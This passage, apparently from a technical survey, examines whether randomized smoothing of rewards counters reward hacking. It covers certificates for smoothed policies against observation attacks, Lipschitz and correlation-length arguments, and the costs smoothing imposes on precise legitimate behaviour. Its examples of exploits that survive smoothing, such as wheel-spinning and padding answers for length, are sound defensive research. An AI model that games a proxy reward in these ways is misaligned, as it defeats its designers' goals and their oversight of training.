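
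Narrow exploits usually stay well below the ceiling. In the hill-and-spike example, where rewards run from 0 to 3, a point 0.2 away from the spike has a smoothed reward of 0.45 under noise of scale 0.2. The ceiling for a move of 0.2 is then 1.46, but the smoothed reward at the top of the spike is only 0.73. A reward reaches the ceiling exactly only when its high-reward region is a half-space, as with a proxy that gives 1 whenever some measured quantity exceeds a threshold. If that quantity can be inflated without doing the task, the theorem's worst case is an exploit as broad as possible, which smoothing doesn't remove.

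### Certificates for total reward in reinforcement learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning have used randomized smoothing theorems to protect a trained policy against an attacker who tampers with its observations. These results apply to runs that are disturbed while the policy is acting, not to recorded trajectories that are edited afterward.

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, add fresh Gaussian noise to every observation before the policy acts on it. An attacker can also change the observations, but the square root of the sum of all squared changes over the whole episode may not exceed a budget B. The attacker can save this budget for important moments, such as when the ball in the video game Pong approaches the paddle.

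The attacker can also adapt, which breaks the original proof. The policy's first action reveals something about the noise in its first observation, and the attacker can use this to choose the second change. Because the second change depends on the first noise, the noisy observations from both steps, taken together, are no longer spread equally in all directions around a fixed point.

Kumar and colleagues prove that adapting does not make the worst case any worse. They first show that for every attacker who acts at random, some deterministic attacker does at least as much damage. They then merge the attacker's last change into the one before it, and repeat this until the whole budget is in a single number of the first observation. Merging leaves the worst-case probability unchanged, because with round noise only the length of a change matters, not its direction. What remains is the same calculation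 along one line. If the smoothed policy reaches some total reward with probability p when nobody attacks, it still does so under attack with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

A policy that wins 90% of its games would still win at least 61% against any attacker with a budget of σ. The same argument gives an upper limit, with a plus sign in place of the minus. For rewards with many possible values, applying the bound to the probability of exceeding each value and adding up the results gives a bound on the expected reward.

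They tested the method on four tasks, with 10,000 episodes per certificate. On Cartpole, a pole-balancing task, and on a version of Pong that ends after one point, the certified floor was higher than the reward an undefended policy earned under an actual attack. A full game of Pong, which is played to 21 points, gave no useful certificate. The theorem must cover environments where one early disturbance ruins every later reward, but the points in Pong are nearly independent. The budget needed to attack every point grows with the square root of the number of points, but the policy tolerates no more noise in a longer game. A guarantee about a smoothed reward would weaken in the same way over a long trajectory.

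*CROP* lets the attacker change every observation by up to ε, which adds up to a length of ε√H over H steps. One of its certificates, *mean smoothing*, subtracts a Lipschitz bound from the average total reward:

floor on the average = average without attack − ε√H · (J_max − J_min)/σ · √(2/π)

J_max and J_min are the highest and lowest total rewards the game allows. The constant √(2/π) is about 0.80, twice the tight value of 0.40, because the proof does not use the fact that the reward stays between its minimum and maximum. For a policy that wins 90% of its games and an attack of total length σ, this formula guarantees a 10% win rate, while the formula from policy smoothing guarantees 61%.

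*Percentile smoothing* doesn't need the range. It replaces the average over noisy runs with a percentile, such as the median. Under attack, the p-th percentile of the total reward is at least as high as the p′-th percentile without attack, where

p′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε√H/σ)

When ε√H = σ, the median under attack is at least the 16th percentile without attack. If the episode is four times as long and the attack per step stays the same, this lower bound drops to the 2nd percentile.

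*CROP* also has a search method for deterministic games. It certifies a radius for the policy's choice at each step, follows every trajectory that an attacker could force, and reports the lowest total reward. The number of trajectories can grow exponentially.

In tests of nine training methods on Pong and the road-crossing game Freeway, percentile floors were much tighter than mean floors. On Freeway, the search method's floor often equaled the reward under an actual attack. Freeway policies could tolerate noise up to σ = 1, but the useful noise range on Pong was about 0.01 to 0.03. On Pong, the search method certified a nonzero reward only for small attacks.

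In *ReCePS*, Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023) treat an attack as a shift in the probabilities of whole trajectories. They limit the shift with an f-divergence, one of a family of measures that includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and use convex optimization to find the lowest average reward that any permitted shift could cause. This also covers attackers who replace a limited number of the policy's actions. On Cartpole and Freeway, they report higher floors than policy smoothing gives, though the advantage is smaller at larger σ. The improvement probably comes from using the samples better, because the policy-smoothing floor is already the best possible given the exact distribution of total rewards. A one-step game whose reward depends only on the first number observed can attain that floor for every reward value at once.

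### Rewards without an upper limit

The theorem fails for reward models, which can output any number, because the second step of the proof relies on the maximum reward of 1. Without a maximum, a reward can keep the same average around τ while assigning ever larger values to an ever smaller and more distant region, which makes the slope of g grow without limit.

For example, suppose a reward grows exponentially along one direction, R(x) = e^(3x/σ). Averaging over noise of scale σ multiplies this reward by about 90 everywhere, so a move of length σ in that direction still multiplies it by about 20, as it did before smoothing. For rewards that grow even faster, the average can be infinite.

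The simplest remedy is to clip the scores to a fixed range from a to b, which limits the slope to 0.40(b − a)/σ. *CROP* does this with the policy's value estimates. Their range is not known in advance, so it is estimated from sampled games, and the clipping keeps the certificate valid even if the estimate is poor. The trainer has to clip the scores before averaging them, because otherwise one enormous score among the copies can still push the clipped average to the maximum. A narrower range gives a stronger guarantee, but if it is too narrow, all very good answers get the same score.

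Another remedy is to replace the average with the median score of the perturbed copies. By the same argument as in percentile smoothing, a move of length σ can raise the median no higher than the 84th percentile of the scores before the move, whatever their range. The median would also stop the earlier exploit that earns 3 under 40% of perturbations and 0 otherwise, because its median is 0. But an exploit that earns 3 under 60% of perturbations and 0 otherwise has a median of 3, more than its average of 1.8. And when a verifier gives only 0 or 1, the median is almost always 0 or 1 too, so the reward again has the jumps that smoothing was meant to remove.

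### From an outside attacker to a policy in training

The certificates assume a fixed limit on how far an attacker can move the input, but a policy in training has no such limit. As the table shows, a move of 3σ raises the ceiling from 0.10 to 0.96. In a long trajectory, 3σ is also a very small change. Suppose a robot's record contains 10,000 joint angles and the noise has a scale of 0.01 radians. A move of σ could change one angle by 0.01 radians, or all of them by 0.0001. Shifting every angle by 0.01 radians, about as much as the noise does, is a move of 100σ, which raises the ceiling to practically 1. Ordinary training could easily change the motion that much.

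A KL penalty limits how much the policy's probabilities change, not the distance between trajectories, so it doesn't provide the missing budget. The ceiling also doesn't directly limit the training signal, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can amplify a tiny gain in smoothed reward.

Training also targets the smoothed score directly. Salman and colleagues did the same when they attacked smoothed classifiers, averaging over several noisy copies of an input to find changes that lower the smoothed score. Their attack became stronger as they used more copies, up to about 128. The certificate still held because they kept each change within a fixed length. Training a policy on S R would likewise favor whatever the smoothed reward overrates, but without a limit on the size of the change.

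If a verifier gives 0 or 1 and the smoothed reward g is 0.9, then 90% of the noisy copies pass, and every trajectory within a distance of σ has a smoothed reward of at least 0.61. A high smoothed reward therefore rules out a brittle exploit, which depends on exact details at that scale, but not a broad one, which works across many similar trajectories. Suppose a simulated robot earns reward for the distance on its wheel counter and learns to spin its wheels in place. Small changes to the recorded wheel positions barely alter the count, so spinning keeps its high reward, and the theorem guarantees that similar ways of spinning will have high smoothed rewards too.

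A brittle exploit can keep its high reward under smoothing if the noise is added to something the policy ignores. The Brute, for example, replays a memorized sequence of actions without using its observations, so no tampering with them could lower its reward. Kumar and colleagues used sticky actions in their Atari experiments to rule out this trivial kind of robustness.

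## Why would a sharp peak in the reward be an error?

If the true reward changes only gradually between similar trajectories, a sharp peak in the proxy reward must contain an error, because the proxy changes faster there than the true reward can. The certificates in the previous section limit how sharp a smoothed reward can be, but they don't prove this assumption about the true reward, which is plausible for a robot's motions and often false for text. Even where the assumption holds, an exploit may not produce a sharp peak, because the proxy can overrate all the similar trajectories too.

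### Two similar trajectories with very different rewards

Suppose the true reward R* is L-Lipschitz. Two trajectories at distance δ then differ in true reward by at most Lδ. If their proxy rewards differ by K > Lδ, at least K − Lδ of that gap is error, so the proxy must be wrong about at least one of the trajectories by (K − Lδ)/2 or more.

In the hill-and-spike example, suppose the hill is the true reward. Its steepest slope is 0.61, so two points 0.2 apart differ in true reward by at most 0.12. The proxy reward is 3 at the top of the spike and almost 0 at a point 0.2 away, so it must be off by at least 1.44 at one of the two points.

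A large gap in reward between similar answers doesn't show which score is wrong. For example, if a strict answer checker accepts "0.5" and rejects "1/2", the low score is the mistake, and smoothing would lower the reward that "0.5" deserves.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) turns the argument into a bound on a reward model's accuracy. It measures accuracy with the Bradley–Terry loss, the negative log of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice. That probability is the logistic function s(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x is the chosen answer's score minus the other's. The excess loss is how much the reward model's average loss exceeds the true reward's.

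Call a pair of answers sharp if they are at most δ apart and their proxy rewards differ by more than K. Let P be the probability that two answers sampled independently from the policy form a sharp pair. If K is larger than Lδ, then

excess loss ≥ 2(s(K) − s(Lδ))² · P

The proof takes three steps:

1. The answers in a sharp pair are close, so the true probability that a rater prefers the first lies between 1 − s(Lδ) and s(Lδ). The reward model's prediction lies above s(K) or below 1 − s(K). The two probabilities therefore differ by at least s(K) − s(Lδ).
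2. The excess loss on a pair is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted probabilities, which is at least twice the square of their difference.
3. No pair has a negative excess loss, so averaging over all pairs gives at least this amount times P.

With K = 2 and Lδ = 0.5, raters would prefer the better answer at most 62% of the time, while the reward model predicts at least 88%. If 10% of pairs are sharp, the excess loss is at least 0.013, which is small compared with the loss of 0.69 per pair from random guessing. Raising K without limit increases this bound only to 0.029, so the bound hardly reflects how large an exploit's reward is.

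A policy can also be hacking when its excess loss is low, because the loss depends only on reward differences between answers the policy samples. If a policy pads every answer and the proxy overrates each of them by 5, all the differences are correct and the excess loss is zero. The bound is useful while a policy samples both an exploit and its low-scoring neighbors, but the bound and the excess loss both drop to zero once the policy writes the same exploit every time.

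### From flat weights to few sharp pairs

Ackermann and colleagues perturb the policy's weights rather than its answers, so they also need to link the two. They argue that at a flat maximum in the weights, sampled pairs are rarely sharp. For the proof, they treat an answer as a single continuous action. They assume a Gaussian policy whose noise Z has a fixed covariance, and a smooth proxy whose slope changes by at most M per unit of distance.

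1. A small change in the weights shifts the mean action. If no weight change up to a certain size costs more than h in average reward, then no shift of the action up to some distance D costs more than h. This step extends a result by Lee and Yoon (2025), in *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, who assumed no loss at all.
2. A smooth function cannot be steep at a point and still fall by at most h everywhere within D of it. The slope of the average reward at the mean action is therefore at most h/D + MD/2. This average is the smoothed reward S R for one action, with the policy's own noise as the perturbation kernel.
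3. The raw proxy's slope there differs from the average's slope by at most M·E|Z|, so it is at most G = h/D + MD/2 + M·E|Z|.
4. Within a distance r = (K/δ − G)/M of the mean action, the slope stays below K/δ, so no two actions there form a sharp pair. A sharp pair needs at least one action farther out, which gives P ≤ 2·Prob(|Z| > r).

Lee and Yoon illustrate the first step with an agent that has to get past two obstacles separated by a narrow gap. After ordinary training, the agent took the shortest path, close to the obstacles. After training for a flat maximum, it kept a safer distance from them.

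The formal result is weaker than it looks because it gives only an upper limit on D, and a guarantee needs a lower limit. Ackermann and colleagues assume that the weights can move the mean action in every direction, which makes some positive D possible, but it could be tiny. The smoothness assumption also excludes the exploits at issue. For the spike in the example, M is 1,200. If the policy's noise has a scale of 0.2, G is above 190, while the steepest slope on the spike is 36, so the result rules out only pairs that could not have existed anyway. In one dimension, this happens for every Gaussian spike narrower than the policy's noise.

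The two results together also don't prove that a flat maximum makes the proxy accurate. Sharp pairs force the loss up, so having fewer of them removes one source of error, but the loss may be high for other reasons. The language-model experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, in which large gradients tended to accompany reward errors, provide better evidence of a link between flatness and accuracy than the proof does.

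### Errors with a correlation length

A statistical model can show how much error we should expect smoothing to remove. Let the proxy be the true reward plus a random error field, R(τ) = R*(τ) + ξ(τ). The error has mean zero and variance v everywhere, and the errors of two trajectories a distance u apart have correlation exp(−u²/(2ℓ²)). Trajectories much closer together than the *correlation length* ℓ have nearly the same error, while those several ℓ apart have almost uncorrelated errors.

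Smoothing replaces ξ(τ) with its average over Gaussian noise of scale σ. The variance of that average is the mean covariance between the errors of two independently perturbed copies, τ + Z and τ + Z′. The difference Z − Z′ is Gaussian with variance 2σ² in each of the d dimensions. In one dimension, averaging exp(−u²/(2ℓ²)) over this difference gives √(ℓ²/(ℓ² + 2σ²)), and the dimensions multiply:

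error variance after smoothing = v · (ℓ²/(ℓ² + 2σ²))^(d/2)

*Noisy-Input Entropy Search for Efficient Robust Bayesian Optimization* (Fröhlich, Klenske and colleagues, 2020) uses the same double average to search for machine settings that still work when someone implements them slightly wrong. The table shows the share of the error variance that remains.

| Correlation length | d = 1 | d = 10 | d = 100 |
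|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ = σ | 0.58 | 0.004 | under 0.001 |
| ℓ = 3σ | 0.90 | 0.37 | under 0.001 |
| ℓ = 10σ | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.37 |
| ℓ = 30σ | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

The right-hand column is encouraging for trajectories, which have many dimensions, only if the error varies equally fast in all of them. *Bayesian optimisation under uncertain inputs* (2019) gives a more general formula with a separate correlation length for each dimension. A dimension with a long correlation length contributes a factor close to 1. If a reward model overrates long answers, its error varies slowly with length and not at all in other directions, so smoothing removes almost none of it, however many dimensions the answer has.

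The effect of smoothing also depends on the shape of the correlation. In *Gaussian Process Prediction under Gaussian Input Error*, Rahman and Taskin (2026) also calculate the average for a rough one-dimensional field with correlation exp(−u/ℓ), in which even close neighbors have noticeably different errors. By their formula, smoothing leaves 0.43 of the variance when ℓ = σ and 0.90 when ℓ = 10σ. This field may be closer to a proxy that jumps, and it is somewhat more favorable to smoothing.

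Fröhlich and colleagues also write a random function as a sum of waves, which makes the effect easier to picture. Averaging shrinks each wave by a factor that depends on its wavelength. A wave of length σ practically disappears, while one of length 20σ keeps 95% of its height. The same rule applies to the waves that make up the true reward, so if the true reward and the error have the same correlation length, smoothing shrinks both equally and the proxy ranks trajectories no better than before. Smoothing improves the ranking only if the error varies faster than the true reward. This condition serves the same purpose as the Lipschitz assumption in the earlier argument.

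There is some reason to expect fast-varying errors in a reward learned from data. *Benign population landscapes do not transfer to empirical risk minimization* (2026) studies a class of nonsmooth problems in which the objective estimated from samples can have sharp false optima near points that are not optima of the true objective. The probability that at least one exists stays above 13.6% no matter how many samples there are. Kim and Sim describe image reward models as "inherently sharp".

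*On the Local Minima of the Empirical Risk* (Jin, Ge and colleagues, 2018) proves that optimizing a smoothed proxy can avoid false optima of this kind. The theorem covers any smooth true objective that depends on d numbers, such as a loss over a network's weights. It requires the proxy to be within about ε^1.5/d of the true objective everywhere, where ε is the desired accuracy. This is very demanding for reward hacking, where the proxy is badly wrong in a few places, by as much as 3 in the hill-and-spike example.

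### Choosing the best of many candidates

Suppose a trainer scores 100 candidates that are different enough for their scores to be independent, and keeps the one with the highest score. The winner will usually be both good and overrated. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the average overestimate as

√(V(1 − λ)) · m

Here V is the variance of the error, λ is the share of the score's variance that comes from true quality, and m is the expected maximum of 100 standard normal draws, about 2.51. In the table, the true reward and the unsmoothed error each have variance 1, and the true reward is assumed to vary too slowly for smoothing to affect it.

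| | Error variance | True reward of the winner | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 1.00 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| ℓ = 10σ, d = 1 | 0.99 | 1.78 | 1.76 |
| ℓ = σ, d = 1 | 0.58 | 2.00 | 1.15 |
| ℓ = 3σ, d = 10 | 0.37 | 2.15 | 0.79 |
| No error | 0.00 | 2.51 | 0.00 |

In practice, a trainer can average over only a few perturbed copies. If full smoothing would leave a share ρ of the error variance, averaging over m′ copies leaves ρ + (1 − ρ)/m′. With ρ = 0.58, eight copies leave 0.63, so more copies would reduce the variance only slightly. Arbuzov uses the same formula for panels of judges. Twelve judges whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent judges. Perturbed copies that share most of their error are no better.

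These gains come from wasting less selection on noise. The true reward never falls in this model, so the gains do not show that smoothing prevents such a fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) points out that with independent Gaussian errors, the gold reward must keep rising as the proxy reward rises. In its experiments the gold reward eventually fell, so some other kind of error must have been involved.

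One possibility is that the error tends to be high where the true reward is low. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) proves that if the error and the true reward are both Gaussian and the true reward has the larger variance, optimizing the proxy still improves the true reward. If the true reward hardly changes over a distance of σ, smoothing cannot reduce the error's variance enough to make a harmful proxy helpful. In a Gaussian model, selecting for the proxy lowers the true reward exactly when the proxy and the true reward have a negative covariance. Smoothing barely changes this covariance, because the part of the error that follows the true reward also hardly changes over a distance of σ.

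Smoothing worked in the hill-and-spike example because the error there was a single rare and enormous spike, very unlike a Gaussian field. The case for smoothing as a defense against hacking, and not just noise, depends on exploits looking like that spike.

### Flat regions can be wrong

A proxy can reward worthless text even if no two answers' rewards differ by more than the Lipschitz limit allows. Suppose the proxy adds 0.01 for every extra word, the extra words are worthless, and the true reward could plausibly change by 0.02 per word. The proxy stays within this limit, but 500 words of padding still add 5 undeserved points.

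Smoothing can even favor such an exploit over good behavior. Suppose good behavior is a peak of height 1 and width 0.5, and the exploit is a bump of height 0.9 and width 5. Good behavior scores higher under the raw proxy. With noise of scale 0.5, its smoothed height falls to 0.71 while the exploit's stays at 0.90, so a policy trained on the smoothed reward would choose the exploit.

Ackermann and colleagues' proof covers only errors from sharp maxima, and they warn that preferring flatness could itself cause reward hacking if the proxy has flat, incorrect maxima. They did not see this in their experiments and knew of no proxy rewards with such maxima. However, *Reward Under Attack* found wide, stable regions of undeserved reward in a small model that grades reasoning steps, which suggests that such proxies exist.

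A commenter on the LessWrong post *Replacing RL w parameter based evolutionary strategies* raises a more general doubt about perturbing a policy's weights. Whether a behavior counts as hacking depends on what the designers wanted, which is not a property of the policy or the proxy, so the commenter sees no reason why all hacks should share something as simple as sensitivity to perturbation. This objection seems right against any claim about all hacks, but smoothing could still help if hacks were brittle more often than good behavior was. The same discussion includes a proposal to test for brittleness directly by measuring how the reward changes around known hacks as the noise increases.

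### When one digit decides

The true reward for a math problem may be 1 for the answer 1234 and 0 for 1235. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that one could say the true reward in reasoning tasks is nonzero only for a unique answer in a specific format, which would violate their assumption.

If distance is the number of token edits, the Lipschitz assumption is either false or rules nothing out. One edit can change the true reward by 1, so L must be at least 1. But different answers are at least one edit apart, and a verifier that gives 0 or 1 never produces a gap larger than 1, so no pair of answers can exceed the Lipschitz limit. With a smaller L, the correct answer's reward would count as an error.

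Whether a sharp peak is an error therefore depends on how distance is measured, and text has no natural measure of distance. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring it in the model's internal representation, where answers with similar meanings should lie close together. Existing text embeddings, which turn a text into a list of numbers meant to capture its meaning, show how this can fail. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested whether 13 embedding models captured numerical details. Their average accuracy was 0.54, where guessing would give 0.5, and they did no better than chance on four-digit integers. A distance based on such embeddings would place 1234 and 1235 very close together.

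Negation may cause the same problem. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example in which changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96 to the original sentence, while negating one of the two sentences gave 0.98. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) cautions that many such comparisons exaggerate the problem. A negation usually keeps most of the words while a faithful paraphrase replaces them, so these comparisons partly measure word overlap. Word overlap explains less of the "very well" result, since both changes are small, but that result is only one example.

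A distance measure could make the true reward change gradually by placing 1234 far from 1235 whenever the last digit matters. But to define that measure, a designer would have to know which differences matter in each task, and knowing this is much of the difficulty of writing a correct reward.

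## How large should the perturbations be, and what do they cost legitimate behavior?

The noise has to be large compared with the width of the exploit and small compared with the width of good behavior, so a usable noise scale exists only if the exploit is narrower. Even then, smoothing lowers the reward of legitimate behavior, especially behavior that depends on precision. The loss also grows with the number of dimensions in the trajectory, so a noise scale that looks tiny can erase the reward for a long one.

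### The loss when the reward is already right

Suppose the proxy equals the true reward R*, so that smoothing can only do harm, and R* is L-Lipschitz. A copy at distance |Z| from the original then differs from it in reward by at most L|Z|. For Gaussian noise in d dimensions, the average of |Z| is at most σ√d, so

|S R*(τ) − R*(τ)| ≤ Lσ√d

*Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (Montenegro, Mussi et al., 2024) proves bounds of this form for noise in a policy's weights and for noise in its actions. It also shows that the policy that maximizes the smoothed objective is at most 2Lσ√d worse than the best policy, because smoothing can undervalue the best policy by up to Lσ√d and overvalue the chosen one by the same amount. In a case constructed in the paper, the loss is at least 0.28Lσ√d, so a better proof could improve the constant but not the dependence on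 √d.

The bound overestimates the loss for a peak with a rounded top. For the one-dimensional hill with σ = 0.2, the bound is 0.12, but the actual loss is 0.02. The slope is zero at the top, so the loss grows with σ² when σ is small, whereas the loss at a pointed peak grows in proportion to σ.

### The hill in 100 dimensions

If the hill from the earlier example has width 1 in each of 100 dimensions, smoothing with σ = 0.2 multiplies its height by 0.98 per dimension, leaving only 14% of the original height. Smoothing also removes the spike almost completely, as intended. But it doesn't lower a plateau with a reward of 0.2 everywhere, so the plateau now scores higher than the good behavior.

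Each of the 100 coordinates changes only slightly, but together the changes put a typical copy about σ√d = 2 away from the original, which is twice the hill's width. The table shows the range of usable noise scales.

| | Hill overtakes spike at | Plateau overtakes hill at |
|---|---|---|
| 1 dimension | σ = 0.14 | σ = 4.9 |
| 100 dimensions, spike narrow in all of them | σ = 0.0075 | σ = 0.18 |
| 100 dimensions, spike narrow in only one | σ = 0.14 | σ = 0.18 |

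In the second row, a wide range of σ still works, but the trainer has to choose a much smaller σ. The third row is more worrying because the exploit needs precision in only one respect, such as the timing of a single movement, and is as tolerant as good behavior in the other 99. Noise has to be large in that one dimension to spoil the exploit, and the same noise in the other 99 lowers the hill. The hill has lost 64% of its height by the time it overtakes the spike, so a plateau at 0.4 would leave no usable scale. A designer who knew which dimension mattered could perturb only that one.

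### Cliff walking

Sutton and Barto (2018) give a well-known example of how noise affects precise behavior in *Reinforcement Learning*. An agent crosses a grid of 4 by 12 squares from one bottom corner to the other, and the squares between those corners are a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for each step and 100 for falling off the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. The shortest path runs along the cliff's edge and takes 13 steps, while a path along the far side of the grid takes 17.

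Two algorithms learn this task while making a random move 10% of the time. Q-learning values each move as if the agent will act perfectly afterwards, and learns the shortest path. Sarsa values each move by what the agent actually does next, including random moves. It therefore gives lower values to the squares near the cliff, as the tutorial *Temporal Difference Learning* explains, and learns the longer, safer path.

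The detour that Sarsa learns is the better route as long as the random moves continue. A random move goes in one of four directions, so each step along the edge has a 2.5% chance of ending in a fall. Over ten steps, the chance of a fall is 22%, which lowers the average score by about 22 points, while the detour lowers it by only 4. Once the random moves stop, the detour wastes four steps on every trip.

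Whether the agent should avoid a path near an edge depends on what the noise represents. Caution is useful if the real floor is slippery, or if the designers don't know exactly where the edge is, since the noise then represents their own uncertainty. If the floor is dry and the map is right, the caution is wasted. Smoothing penalizes the edge path in all of these cases, just as it penalizes a brittle exploit, because both score well but fail after a small change.

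Sutton and Barto add that both algorithms end up on the shortest path if the random moves gradually become rarer. A trainer could likewise reduce σ toward the end of training to recover precise behavior, but that would also restore the reward of any brittle exploit the policy can reach.

### Measured losses in accuracy and return

In the ImageNet experiments by Cohen and colleagues, the smoothed classifier was correct on 67% of images at σ = 0.25, 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1. More noise allowed larger certified radii, so the best σ depended on the radius. For a radius of 1, the best σ was 0.5, which certified 37% of the images.

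These figures are from 2019, and later methods do better. In *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) describe several, including denoisers that clean the noisy image before classification. They single out one that uses a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, as a substantial advance.

A denoiser helps because much of the lost accuracy came from the network handling noisy images poorly, not from the noise removing information. Reward models have the same problem. A perturbed trajectory may score badly because its behavior is worse, or because it is unlike the reward model's training data. Better training or a denoiser can fix the second problem but not the first. A denoiser might also restore an exploit that the perturbation had disrupted.

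For policies, Montenegro and colleagues measured return against σ on three simulated bodies: Swimmer, Hopper and HalfCheetah. They trained with noise of fixed variance, between 0.01 and 100, and then switched it off to test the policy. The gap between the noisy and the noise-free return grew with σ, as their theorem predicts. But the best noise-free policies came from intermediate variances:

| What the noise perturbs | Swimmer | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
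|---|---|---|---|
| The policy's weights | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| The actions | 1 | 10 | 10 |

With too little noise, learning can slow down and get stuck on a poor local optimum. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) also finds that an intermediate σ works best in tasks with a limit on cost. These effects complicate any test of smoothing against reward hacking, because noise may raise the true reward by improving exploration rather than by reducing exploits.

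### Do the dimension limits of randomized smoothing apply?

Xia and colleagues discuss a theorem which seems to rule out smoothing for long inputs. It limits the certified radius to

radius < (5/√d) · ρ

where ρ is the radius of a ball that contains about the same share of the noise as the share of noisy copies with the winning label. For Gaussian noise in many dimensions, ρ is close to σ√d. The two factors of √d cancel, and the limit is about 5σ whatever the dimension. It shrinks as 1/√d only if the total length of the noise, σ√d, has to stay fixed.

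For the 100-dimensional hill, it does have to stay fixed. But Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate more noise per pixel before their content becomes unrecognizable, because neighboring pixels repeat much of the same information. Xia and colleagues use this redundancy to raise the limit by splitting each image into two smaller ones, smoothing them separately and adding up the votes. A trajectory with one decisive step can't be split this way, because only one of the halves would contain that step.

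*Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues, 2022) argues that such limits come from the certificates rather than from smoothing itself. The usual certificate uses only the share of copies with the winning label and assumes the worst about everything else. For a cone-shaped decision boundary in many dimensions, it can certify no robustness for a perfectly safe classifier. Probing the classifier with several noise distributions gives tighter certificates, although in general the number needed for a nearly exact certificate grows exponentially with d.

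This objection seems right about certificates, but it doesn't apply to the hill's drop from 1 to 0.14. The 0.14 is the exact value of the smoothed reward, so a better proof won't raise it.

### A theory of the smoothing bandwidth

*Contextual Bandits with Continuous Actions* (Krishnamurthy, Langford and colleagues, 2019) studies a simpler problem in which the best amount of smoothing can be worked out. In each of T rounds, a learner sees a situation, picks an action between 0 and 1, and observes only that action's loss. The learner smooths each action a by drawing uniformly from the interval between a − h and a + h. The bandwidth h plays the role of σ.

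In one bandit example, the loss is 1/10 at a single secret action, the "needle", and 1/4 + 1.5·|a − 1/2| everywhere else. No learner can find the needle in finitely many rounds. Smoothing with any h above zero removes it, and the best smoothed action is 1/2. A brittle exploit has the same shape, but designers want to remove it, whereas the needle in the bandit problem is a real improvement that smoothing gives up.

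The total excess loss over the best smoothed policy grows as √(T/h), up to a logarithmic factor. A wide bandwidth makes learning faster because each observation is informative about all the actions within h, which leaves only about 1/h really different actions to compare. But if the loss is L-Lipschitz, smoothing can raise the loss of the best action by up to Lh per round. Leaving out the logarithmic factor, the sum to minimize is

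√(T/h) + TLh

The best bandwidth h is proportional to L^(−2/3) · T^(−1/3), where L measures how fast the reward changes and T is the number of rounds. The best bandwidth is therefore narrower when the reward changes faster, and it shrinks to one tenth of its width when the number of rounds grows a thousandfold.

Usually nobody knows L or the best bandwidth in advance. Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that an algorithm that must do well at every bandwidth h can achieve an excess loss of √T/h, but can't achieve √(T/h) at all bandwidths at once. At h = 0.01, the first loss is ten times the second. If the algorithm explores little enough to do well at a wide bandwidth, it may never find a good region that is narrow.

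The bandit learner in this theory observes the true loss, with some randomness, so it can compare bandwidths by their results. But when the reward is a proxy that can be hacked, a trainer who compares noise scales by the proxy reward they achieve will tend to choose σ = 0, because the highest smoothed reward can never exceed the highest raw reward. Choosing σ therefore requires some outside evidence about the true reward, such as a gold model or a collection of known exploits.

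### The error from using a few copies

Suppose a verifier accepts 80% of an answer's perturbed copies. Each copy's score of 0 or 1 then has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4, and an average over 16 copies has a standard error of 0.4/√16 = 0.1. Halving the error takes 64 copies, and reducing it to 0.01 takes 1,600.

This error inflates the winning score when a trainer picks the best of many answers. Among 100 equally good answers, the highest scorer will usually be one whose 16 copies all happened to pass, so its score of 1 will be 0.2 too high. Ordinary policy training is less vulnerable when every step uses fresh noise, because the policy can't predict which copies it will get, and the errors average out over many steps. But if the trainer reuses the same 16 perturbations to save effort, their average is a fixed function with fixed errors, which the policy can learn to exploit.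 Jakobi blamed the same mistake for the robot controllers that exploited noise repeated in every trial.

Comparing answers takes far fewer perturbed copies than certifying them. With 100 copies per image, Cohen and colleagues' classifier took 0.15 seconds to make a prediction and abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. Certifying a prediction took 100,000 copies and 110 seconds. GRPO only needs to rank the answers in a group, so a trainer can use a number of copies at the low end of this range.

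### Mean, median or low percentile

The trainer also has to decide how to combine the copies' scores. The table compares three rules, assuming enough copies to make sampling error negligible.

| Scores of the perturbed copies | Mean | Median | 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sturdy good answer: always 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Delicate good answer: 1 on 70%, otherwise 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Brittle exploit: 3 on 40%, otherwise 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
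| Less brittle exploit: 3 on 60%, otherwise 0 | 1.8 | 3 | 0 |
| Broad exploit: always 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2 |

The 10th percentile is the only rule that stops both brittle exploits, but it also gives the delicate good answer no reward. Of the three rules, the median gives the delicate answer the most reward but works worst against the less brittle exploit. All three score the broad exploit above both good answers.

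Low percentiles are also harder to estimate than the mean or median. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error from 16 copies is 0.10 for the mean, about 0.13 for the median, and about 0.17 for the 10th percentile. Estimating the 10th percentile as precisely as the mean takes almost three times as many copies.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues use a compromise called *median of means*. They divide the observations into batches, average each batch, and take the median of the averages. This limits the influence of a few extreme values, which would help with a reward model that gives an enormous score to one copy in a hundred. It does little against an exploit that succeeds on 40% of copies, because nearly every batch average is close to 1.2 when the batches are large.

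### The smoothing a random policy already does

A policy that chooses actions at random somewhat smooths its own reward. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note more generally that smoothing the policy gives the same average as smoothing the loss.

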